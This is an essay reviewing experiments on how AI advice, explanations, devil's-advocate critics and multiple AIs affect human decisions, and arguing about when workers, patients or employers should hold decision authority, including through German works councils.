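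A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that 80% of surgical patients with sepsis have a fast pulse, compared with 20% of those without sepsis. The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about +1.39. If 30% of patients with sepsis have no fever, compared with 90% of those without sepsis, the ratio is 1/3 and the weight is about −1.10. For a patient with a fast pulse and no fever, the weights add up to +0.29, which is weak evidence for sepsis. If 10% of surgical patients have sepsis, these two findings raise this patient's probability from 10% to about 13%.

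Adding the weights is correct only if pulse and temperature vary independently among patients with the same diagnosis, and they don't, because fever speeds up the pulse. Le and colleagues' software relies on the same simplifying assumption about its own data. Users can correct for some of the software's mistakes by ignoring facts they consider irrelevant. For example, a doctor viewing a picture of a skin lesion could disregard dense hair even if the software gave it a large weight.

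Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price, based on six facts such as the house's age and location. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without an answer. Participants divided 100 points between the price levels according to how likely they thought each was, and the researchers calculated an error score from these points.

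| | AI's answer and evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw the AI's answer agreed with it in 82% of the cases where it was right and 74% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were barely telling the two apart. With evidence on all three prices, the figures were 76% and 53%. That is a clear improvement in judgement, although the gain in the error score was small. (The first row of the table also includes mistakes that participants would have made without any help, so it overstates how often the AI misled them.)

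Another 95 people did the same task and explained their decisions in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices usually referred to it more than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. Hiding the AI's answer did not stop it from misleading them, though. One house had a high price, but the evidence favoured medium, and all the participants chose medium. Anyone who adds up the evidence for each option can work out what the AI would have recommended.

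Kornowicz (2024) got a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. One group had no AI. In the group closest to Miller's proposal, participants could click to see the evidence for and against.

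| Help from the AI | Error score (lower is better) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error score could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that evidence on request helped. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Participants with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer facts when they described how they had decided. The average was 3.1 facts without AI and 1.6 with evidence on request. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even when it made no recommendation.

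Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Kornowicz's question had only two answers, so any fact that counts for one counts equally against the other, and evidence on both adds little to evidence on one. With three house prices, evidence on each can show that a second price is almost as well supported as the first. Some participants in Kornowicz's experiment also had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% of them looked at both sides every time. Having to ask cannot be the whole explanation, because the group that saw the evidence automatically also did not do significantly better than people without AI.

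The choice of cases probably mattered too. Le and colleagues picked houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favors any design that makes people follow the AI less. Kornowicz's AI was right about three-quarters of the time. Le and colleagues also had no group without AI, so their experiment shows that evidence on every option was better than two other kinds of help, but not whether it was better than no help. Neither experiment included a question about whether participants felt they had made the decision themselves.

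### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early and influential experiment. Some participants had to ask for the AI's answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Participants were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But as Kornowicz notes, participants' overall performance did not improve, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An employer who chose software by staff preference would probably reject the version that best protected staff's judgement.

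Le and colleagues' second group was in effect a later test of a related design, which shows the AI's reasons but hides its answer. The results were similar. Agreement with wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points, but disagreement with right answers rose by 23, and the error score did not improve. Many participants could not tell which price the evidence was meant to support, so they ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. In an earlier study by Gajos and Mamykina, explanations without a recommendation had led to better decisions and more learning. Le and colleagues suspect that the answer was easier to infer from the explanation in that task.

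Professionals who answer first may stick to their own view. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. A hospital that adopted this order would get independent judgements from its staff but might lose some of the benefit of the AI.

A Norwegian hospital tried this order with real patients. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows the development of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used it with nine infants, and one of the researchers spent 73 hours observing them. For ethical reasons, the clinicians could see the prediction only after deciding on the infant's treatment.

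The developers expected to have to explain how the software worked. But when it gave a risk of 1% for an infant the clinicians were slightly worried about, one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike". The developers then added a graph showing the estimated risk for every five seconds of the video, so the clinicians could rewatch the suspicious moments. For the next infant, the clinicians checked a late rise in the graph, saw a clenched fist, and judged that a clenched fist without other signs was usually a coincidence.

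The eighth infant was the hardest test. The clinicians had judged the risk to be low, but the software put it at 76%. "What did I miss?" the same clinician asked. She watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

The clinicians had already formed a view, the software gave them something specific to check, and the decision remained theirs. The nurse in the earlier sepsis example would need much the same from her software. However, the clinicians' software also gave its own answer, so this was not evaluative AI in the strict sense, even though Sporsem and colleagues interpret it that way. The study also had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one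 or two years old, so nobody could tell at the time whether the software's warning was justified. The clinicians also had time to rewatch a video and assess the infant further, which a nurse on a busy ward might not have.

### An AI as devil's advocate

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, assigned a language model to disagree. People recruited online worked in groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a separate AI's prediction, discussed the case with the group, and then made a final prediction, with the majority deciding for the group. The researchers deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. It was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% for those defendants.

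A devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5 argued against the AI's prediction in some groups and against the majority in others. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion. Groups relied on the AI significantly more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction and replied to what people said. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect.

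This result supports using an AI to criticise another AI more than using it to criticise people. Even the successful version helped mainly with defendants like those in the training data. It helped less with the group the researchers had left out of that data, where the AI was about as good as a coin flip and people most needed a warning. The groups with the most successful devil's advocate performed best but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, perhaps because an argument makes people more aware of how uncertain they are.

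An AI's disagreement might also help a junior team member who is afraid to speak up. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one. The junior knew that the seniors would later decide whether he or she got a bonus. Every group did one task without AI and one with it.

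In half of the groups, the AI raised a counterargument after every eight messages. Juniors' average satisfaction with the process was 4.9 out of 7 in these discussions, compared with 3.8 in discussions without AI. The other groups used a system that *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had described a year earlier. It let the junior send private messages to the AI, which rephrased them and presented them as its own opinion. This was meant to protect juniors, but their satisfaction was only 2.9, and they felt less safe speaking up than juniors without AI (3.2 compared with 4.3).

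Interviews suggest why. The seniors did not know that some of the AI's messages came from the junior, and they dismissed them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The juniors then watched the group disregard arguments they had made themselves. A nurse whose hospital passed on her objections through software could see them ignored in the same way.

Neither version gave juniors much power. About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. When the AI raised counterarguments, juniors were happier with the process but did not feel significantly more influential, so satisfaction is not evidence that workers have a real say. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, and there were only 12 juniors in each version. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar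 benefits of counterarguments in 12 groups. Its figures for juniors match those in the later paper, so it appears to describe part of the same experiment rather than independently confirm the result.

Research on human groups gives another reason for doubt. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that sincere dissent works better than dissent from someone told to play devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues note that people struggle to argue persuasively for a view they don't hold and may worry about being disliked. They hope a language model can avoid both problems. It has no place in the group to lose, and it can produce fluent arguments for almost anything.

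But sincere dissent is also informative. When a colleague who usually agrees with you objects, that alone is a reason to reconsider, because she would have been less likely to object if you were right. A machine that must object to everything would have objected either way, so the ratio in the weight-of-evidence formula is 1, the weight is 0, and only the content of the objection can matter. Some seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment seem to have sensed this, complaining that the AI had no clear position and changed its stance as the group's consensus changed.

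An AI could come closer to sincere dissent by objecting only when its own analysis supported a different conclusion, but its objections would then amount to recommendations.

Design work may have no single right answer to recommend. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI based on GPT-4.1. The AI raised four objections on behalf of people such as city staff or older residents. The students marked which were useful and could tell the AI which decisions they considered settled. The AI then raised four more objections.

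| Average per student | Reviewed own work | Written instructions | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| How much they reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| How much the activity changed their thinking (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Some objections led to sensible changes. One student had planned a chatbot to resolve all questions online. After the AI pointed out that older people might not use a computer or smartphone, the student had the chatbot pass conversations on to the city's call centre. Students marked about half of the objections as useful and a quarter as not useful. Eleven of the 15 told the AI to leave certain ideas alone, so they kept control over what was open to debate.

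Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adversarial collaboration, because the students committed first, faced objections to their own work, and made the final decisions. Han and Martelaro counted changes and asked students for their impressions, but they did not establish whether the websites got better. The written instructions produced about as much reconsideration as the AI, so a good checklist might provide some of the benefit more cheaply.

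### Advice from several AIs

People can also get a second opinion by asking more than one AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 online workers in Japan. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation.

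Three AIs were better than one for two of the subjects. For income, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one for any subject. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the AIs had all learned from the same data, so they probably shared many mistakes. Commercial language models may also share many mistakes.

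Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether people followed their advice. When three AIs unanimously gave the right answer about someone's income and the participant had been wrong, the participant switched to it 90% of the time. When they were unanimously wrong and the participant had been right, the participant kept the right answer only 21% of the time. When one of the three AIs disagreed with the others, the first figure fell to 46% and the second rose to 60%, so people were much better at resisting wrong advice but much worse at accepting right advice. Some of this difference may be due to the cases, since AIs are more likely to disagree about difficult ones. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy.

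This was also one of the few experiments to ask people whether they felt they had made the decisions on their own initiative. In the income task, the average answer on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.9 with one AI, 3.1 with three and 4.2 with five. People with three AIs felt less in charge than those with one, even though they were more accurate. The number of AIs made no significant difference to this feeling in the other two tasks.

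However, people can feel more in control of a decision without having more control over it. In a further test, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three AIs names, faces and a conversational tone. For income, people's sense of having decided rose from 3.1 back to 3.9, but they switched to the AIs' answer about as often as before (63%, compared with 64%). An employer who relied on a staff survey could easily mistake this feeling for actual independence.

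### Accuracy, time and annoyance

The best evidence that these designs improve decisions comes from situations where the AI was often wrong. In Le and colleagues' study, showing people evidence on all three prices instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the AI's right answers by about 7 percentage points and with its wrong answers by about 21. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, and every wrong answer they avoided became a right one, the recommendation would lead to more right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 77 of 100 cases right with the recommendation, 73 with the evidence, and 90 by copying the AI.

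This illustration is rough, because people might well follow a better AI more closely, but it shows why less over-reliance is not always an improvement. Withholding the answer or showing a dissenting AI mostly made people follow advice less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. That tradeoff is worthwhile where the AI is unreliable or its mistakes are much more harmful than the worker's. Chiang and colleagues' interactive devil's advocate is an encouraging exception, because it made groups' reliance on the AI more appropriate overall.

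The extra time these designs took varied. In Le and colleagues' experiment, all three groups took about 18 minutes for 12 houses, and Kornowicz's participants spent 10 to 16 seconds longer per case when they had evidence. Dealing with objections can take much longer. Han and Martelaro set aside 15 minutes for objections and at least another 15 for revising the design. That much time is reasonable for a website, but a nurse deciding about sepsis would need one or two short objections.

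Reactions to such designs varied. The design students rated working with their critic as fairly enjoyable (5.1 out of 7), although one felt it had dismissed everything as worthless. Other participants disliked cognitive forcing, perhaps because they were waiting for an answer the computer already had, whereas the students were getting ideas they might have missed. No experiment compared the two designs directly. Workers might also become less patient after many objections, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out.

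Only the Norwegian study, which had three clinicians, was set in a workplace. None of the studies randomly assigned professionals to do their own jobs with or without such a design, and none used a model released in 2026. The devil's advocates ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the software that predicted house prices, incomes and reoffending was much simpler. Today's models would probably raise better objections and miss fewer of a worker's mistakes, but they might also be more convincing when they were wrong.

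## When should accuracy outweigh the worker's claim to decide?

Leaving a decision with a worker doesn't reduce accuracy if she decides at least as well as the AI would. If she doesn't, somebody bears the consequences of the extra mistakes. To find out which is the case, researchers have to compare the results of the worker alone, the AI alone, and the worker with the AI's help. Many experiments don't measure how the AI does alone.

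### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

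The losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options (−0.27). In tasks such as writing or drawing, the average was a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Relative ability mattered more. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46), and where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (−0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns, with the same software accuracy and the same kind of participants:

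| Share of right answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the arrangements they studied, so the results are fairly direct evidence of how much accuracy is lost when people can overrule an AI that is better than they are at the task.

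Most of those people were not experts, but professionals can have the same trouble. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They sometimes saw an AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

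The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.26, where 1 would be full weight). They also wrongly treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's estimate probably already takes the same shadow into account, so it gives her a reason to lower her figure. But she may instead treat it as further evidence of disease, because 30% is well above 10%. If she gave it the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise her figure to about 59%. Seeing the AI's estimate made the radiologists in their study less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and more accurate when it was confident that the disease was absent.

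Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested much weaker AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably out of date. Results were better where the person and the AI did different parts of the task, but those experiments differed in other ways too,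 so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that show how much doctors gained and how much they missed in an experiment with AI advice. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw the answer of an AI called CORA with its sources, and could then revise their own answers. Together they made 736 decisions.

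| | Right decisions out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Doctors who always knew which of the two was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors exercised judgement, accepting 64% of the corrections they needed and resisting 65% of the wrong answers that could have misled them, but they would have done better by copying CORA's answers. CORA's sources contributed to their mistakes. When doctors thought a source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. CORA ran on Llama 4, which was not a leading model. With GPT-5, the same system got 93% right on a larger set of such questions.

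Stronger AI has not closed the gap either. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. The doctors wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Including every suggestion would have made their plans better than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's, because the doctors had also thought of things it missed. The scoring probably favoured the AI somewhat, since it counted a step as omitted if a doctor took it for granted and did not write it down.

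*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three earlier randomised trials and reports that doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them.

One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions it could not solve. Experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most never told participants whether they had been right. The pairs tended to beat both the person and the AI when participants got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, but tended to do worse when they got explanations without feedback.

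### Why an employer might leave the decision to a worker

In these experiments, participants were given the information on a screen. At work, a person often has to find it herself, and she has little reason to look if what she finds will not affect the decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built an economic model of this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an AI can make choices that suit the employer better than a worker's, because the worker has her own interests. But only the worker can make the effort to learn more about a case, and she is more willing to do so if she will decide. When the employer needs that effort, it is more likely to give her authority, and may even prefer to invest less in making the AI reliable.

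Letting a worker make the final decision can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether she studies the cases. Suppose an AI alone is right in 90 of 100 cases. A worker who can override it is right in 94 if she studies each case and weighs the AI's advice well, but in only 82 if she doesn't study the cases and overrides the AI on vague impressions.

| Who decides | What the worker does | Right out of 100 |
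|---|---|---|
| The AI | Does not study, since it would change nothing | 90 |
| The worker | Studies every case | 94 |
| The worker | Studies half of them | 88 |
| The worker | Studies none | 82 |

If the worker studies a share s of the cases, she gets 82 + 12s right, which beats the AI's 90 only if she studies over two-thirds of the cases. The employer should therefore let her decide if it expects her to study that many, and let the AI decide if she is too busy to. An employer that lets her decide and then doubles her caseload may get worse results than the AI would have produced.

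The worker's time also matters. If studying 100 cases takes her 20 hours, the four additional right answers take five hours each. That time is well spent if the errors are missed cancers, but probably wasted if they are misfiled invoices.

The worker makes a similar calculation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI's answer even when her own would be more accurate, because working out her own takes effort. In the example, she would be right 90 times by copying the AI, so studying gains her four right answers. If a supervisor backed her in only a quarter of her disagreements with the AI, studying would gain about one. It would also gain only one if the AI improved to 93 and nothing else changed, even if she had full authority. A better AI can thus weaken her motive to work out her own answers, which made her authority worth having, although in practice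 it would probably improve her results too.

### When good advice stops people from looking

Even sound advice can lead to worse decisions if people stop gathering information after they receive it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) proved in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this can happen even to someone who knows exactly how reliable the AI is, but only when there are three or more possibilities. When there are only two, such as sepsis or no sepsis, the AI's advice never makes that person's decisions worse on average.

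In their example, a treatment is worth 3 points for each severe patient, 1 point for each low-risk patient and −3 points for each patient it would harm because of a condition that rules it out. Of 100 patients, 10 are severe, 30 are low-risk and 60 would be harmed. The doctor can't tell them apart without tests, which take effort. Without AI, and given the effort assigned to testing in the example, her best policy is to test enough to treat about 9 of the severe patients, 13 of the low-risk ones and 1 of those it would harm, for a total benefit of about 36 points.

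Now suppose an AI identifies all the severe patients without error. The doctor treats all 10, which gives 30 points of benefit. The treatment would harm two-thirds of the others, and testing them could add at most the small benefit to low-risk patients. Testing is no longer worth her effort, so she treats none of the others. The total benefit falls from 36 points to 30, although the AI made no mistakes and she responded sensibly.

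The doctor is better off, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost benefit, but the patients are worse off. A hospital could prevent this by paying for the tests or requiring them for everyone the AI has not flagged. Chen and colleagues also describe a case with four possibilities in which the advice leads people to keep investigating, but to examine less important distinctions.

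The guarantee for two possibilities is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on people interpreting the AI correctly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study misinterpreted the AI on questions with two possibilities.

Another reason to leave decisions with workers is that they may get better at making them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models software that chooses which test results a doctor should use. In its example, she greatly overrates the most informative of three tests. If the software leaves that test out, her average error is 0.09 per patient. If it includes all three, her error is 0.25 for the first patient and, if she learns from that single use, zero afterwards. By the third patient, her total error is then lower than if the software had left the test out. Real doctors learn more slowly, so more patients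 would be subject to the larger errors while they learn.

These arguments all justify a worker's authority by its results, so an employer who accepts them can withdraw that authority when the results change. The employer's interests may also differ from the worker's. In Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, two workers keep control of their own actions while an AI passes information between them. The policy that is best for the firm can leave both workers worse off than if they had talked to each other directly.

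### Where Malone and colleagues give way

Malone and colleagues accept that accuracy or the end user's autonomy can outweigh epistemic harm to workers. They write that when a doctor has to determine whether a tumour is cancerous, getting the right answer and letting the patient make an informed choice matter most. They think such cases may call for ordinary collaboration, in which the AI gives its own answer. They favour protecting the worker's judgement when little is at stake for the end user, when the worker knows something the AI doesn't, when she has low status, or when the decision concerns her own working conditions.

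Letting accuracy outweigh doctors' claim to decide in the tumour example is a major concession, because they lose authority where they value it most. Diagnosing cancer is the kind of judgement they train for years to make, and it gives their work much of its meaning. For low stakes, Malone and colleagues give the example of a radio DJ choosing music to get listeners dancing. They suppose that an AI could do this better every time, but that a slightly better playlist would not justify the harm to the DJ's agency. This is convincing, but a right to decide only when mistakes hardly matter would be of little use to a surgeon.

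High stakes make accuracy more important, but they do not show which arrangement is more accurate. If a doctor who studies a scan adds something useful to the AI's answer, the patient is better off when she has enough authority to make studying it worthwhile, but if she adds only errors, the patient is better off when the AI decides alone. Ordinary collaboration is best for the patient only if the doctor uses the AI's answer well, which many doctors in the experiments above did not. An AI that criticised her reasoning might work better, though nobody has tested this properly on high-stakes work.

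A worker's private knowledge is a good reason to listen to her, but this is an argument about accuracy. Malone and colleagues point out that a nurse may know what a patient values and whether he can follow a treatment plan. She can tell the AI some of this, and the patient may tell a chatbot himself. The AI would still lack what she cannot easily put into words and what she would notice only if she were responsible for the decision.

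The conditions that Malone and colleagues set conflict when a low-status worker makes a high-stakes decision. If a nurse is deciding about sepsis, her relatively low status favours her claim to decide, but the risk that the patient will die favours the AI. They do not say how to weigh the two. It seems wrong to put a patient at greater risk because his nurse lacks prestige. Her status is a better reason to investigate whether the hospital has underrated her, and to give her more say elsewhere.

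Workers' claim to decide is strongest when the decision concerns their own schedules. An algorithm may fill shifts more efficiently, but nurses have to live with the result, and the benefit to patients is often small. Efficiency is also mostly the employer's measure of success, so a rota that saves 2% on overtime is not more accurate than one that lets a nurse take her son to school. Patients still need enough staff overnight, so the hospital can set minimum staffing levels and let the nurses decide how to meet them.

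### What is left when the AI is better?

As AI outperforms experts at more tasks, fewer workers will be able to claim authority over a decision on the grounds that they make it best. Workers may still notice things the AI misses, as the doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial did. But a second AI can catch some of these things too, so an employer who wants a second opinion will not always need a person. In the same study, teams of models from different companies made fewer harmful errors than single models, provided that a strong model did the final review.

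Other reasons for leaving a decision with a person do not depend on her being more accurate. But they justify less authority for workers than workers might hope, and sometimes they justify giving authority to someone other than the worker.

Some decisions depend on values. An AI may predict better than any doctor that a treatment will give a patient three more months of life but leave him too weak to travel. No record of accuracy can settle whether he should have it, because that depends on what he wants from those months. This reason not to let the AI decide will hold however accurate AI becomes, but it supports the patient's claim to decide, not the doctor's. The doctor's role is to help him understand the choice, and to speak up if the AI's recommendation is based on the assumption that he wants to live as long as possible. Likewise, the board of the farming cooperative in the Anthropic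 trial should have decided what it meant by productivity, instead of leaving that to an analyst or her AI agent. Workers themselves have a stronger claim to decide when employers hire them for their taste, as with the DJ.

Noti and colleagues note that people often keep the final decision for reasons of accountability, even where an algorithm performs better. But the person accountable for a decision need not be the worker handling the case. For example, a hospital could let an AI decide routine cases and name a senior doctor to review disputed ones and answer to patients for the rest. That would satisfy much of the demand for accountability while leaving most nurses with less to decide.

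Dignity gives a worker a claim to make some decisions at work, even if an AI would decide better, but it doesn't entitle her to any particular decision. A job in which she decides nothing is a bad job, however well the software performs. A nurse who plans her patients' day, settles the rota with her colleagues and decides when to call a doctor can lose one of these decisions to an AI and still have a job worth having. But if the hospital took them all away one by one, each time for a small gain in accuracy, she could fairly object, even if each step looked reasonable.

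### Who should pay for a worker's authority?

Letting workers make decisions that an AI would make better leads to more errors. Suppose the AI would be right in 95 of 100 cases and a nurse with its help would be right in 93. Over 10,000 decisions, letting the nurse decide leads to 200 more errors. If each error means repeating a $20 blood test, the hospital loses $4,000, which it can treat as a cost of good working conditions, like rest breaks or decent chairs. But if each error is a missed infection, patients are harmed so that the nurse can keep her authority.

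The second case is hard to justify on the grounds of the worker's dignity. The patient did not agree to the risk and, unlike a radio listener who can change the station, usually can't go elsewhere. An employer that wants to preserve workers' authority for the sake of their dignity should therefore spend the money and time needed to keep patients from suffering extra errors. It can hire enough staff for workers to study their cases, tell them the outcomes, or pay for a second reader. In the earlier invented example, giving the worker time to study every case instead of half would raise her right answers from 88 to 94, above the AI's 90.

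If a serious gap remains after that, the AI should make the decision, and the employer should give the worker other decisions where mistakes do less harm or the gap is smaller. The firm saves money by using the AI, so it can reasonably spend some of the savings on this. The cost of accountability should be shared more widely, through taxes or prices, because everyone who may one day be a patient benefits when somebody has to answer to patients.

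Some patients will also prefer a doctor's judgement to a more accurate machine's, and accept the greater risk of error themselves. They are entitled to make that choice, as long as the hospital tells them how often each has been right.

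## How can workers secure decision rights that an employer cannot withdraw at will?

A hospital that pays to preserve its nurses' authority this year can stop next year. It chose the sepsis software, set the alert threshold and decided how nurses must respond to alerts, and it can change any of these without asking them. Adversarial collaboration, in which an AI questions a nurse's decisions, has the same weakness because a manager can have the AI make the decisions instead. A good design therefore needs a rule about who may change it.

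An employer can also grant a right to override automated decisions without changing anything else. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system at its Baltimore warehouse automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". When the letter became public, Amazon answered that supervisors could override the process. By Amazon's count, the warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people, dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. If supervisors rarely intervened, the override gave those workers little protection.

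The freedom to withdraw a decision right can hurt the employer too. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a worker is more willing to study her cases if she will decide them, and the same reasoning applies to learning a skill. Suppose a nurse needs 60 hours to learn to recognise one kind of false alert, and that this saves her 40 hours each year she makes the decision. If she will keep the decision for two years, learning saves her 20 hours overall. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of losing it after the first year, she can expect to save only 40 + 0.4 × 40 = 56 hours, so she won't learn the skill. The hospital would get a more skilled nurse if it committed to leaving the decision with her for both years.

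Decision rights should not be permanent. Patients would suffer if nurses could indefinitely block an AI that had become much better than them at recognising sepsis. But before withdrawing a decision right, an employer should have to justify the change to somebody who can refuse it, delay it or have it reviewed.

### What can workers block?

Workers' representatives can have several kinds of influence over a new system, and these differ mainly in what happens when they object.

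| Form of influence | What the employer must do | If the representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell them about the planned system | The employer may go ahead |
| Consultation | Discuss it with them before introducing it | The employer may go ahead after the discussion |
| Co-decision | Reach an agreement with them | The employer must wait for an agreement or an arbitrator's ruling |
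| Collective bargaining | Negotiate a contract with their union | The union can refuse to sign and, in many cases, strike |

Employees in a German firm can elect a works council, a committee that represents them to management. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, sets out what the council can demand. The employer must explain a planned AI system's functions, purpose and effects on employees before making the final decision, and must consult the council before the rollout. The council can enforce both duties in a labour court, but a win only gets it the information or consultation it was owed. It has more power over health and safety, where it can seek an injunction or take the dispute to a conciliation committee.

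The works council's strongest right covers technology that can monitor workers' performance or behaviour. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, tells its members in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) that employee representatives hold "a veto, not just a voice" over such technology. Management cannot introduce the system first and negotiate afterwards, but if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can decide for them.

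The result is usually a works agreement, a written contract between the employer and the works council. According to the CHRO Association, it has direct legal effect on the employment relationship, binds the employer for a set term and takes months to end. A decision right written into such an agreement comes close to one that the employer cannot withdraw at will.

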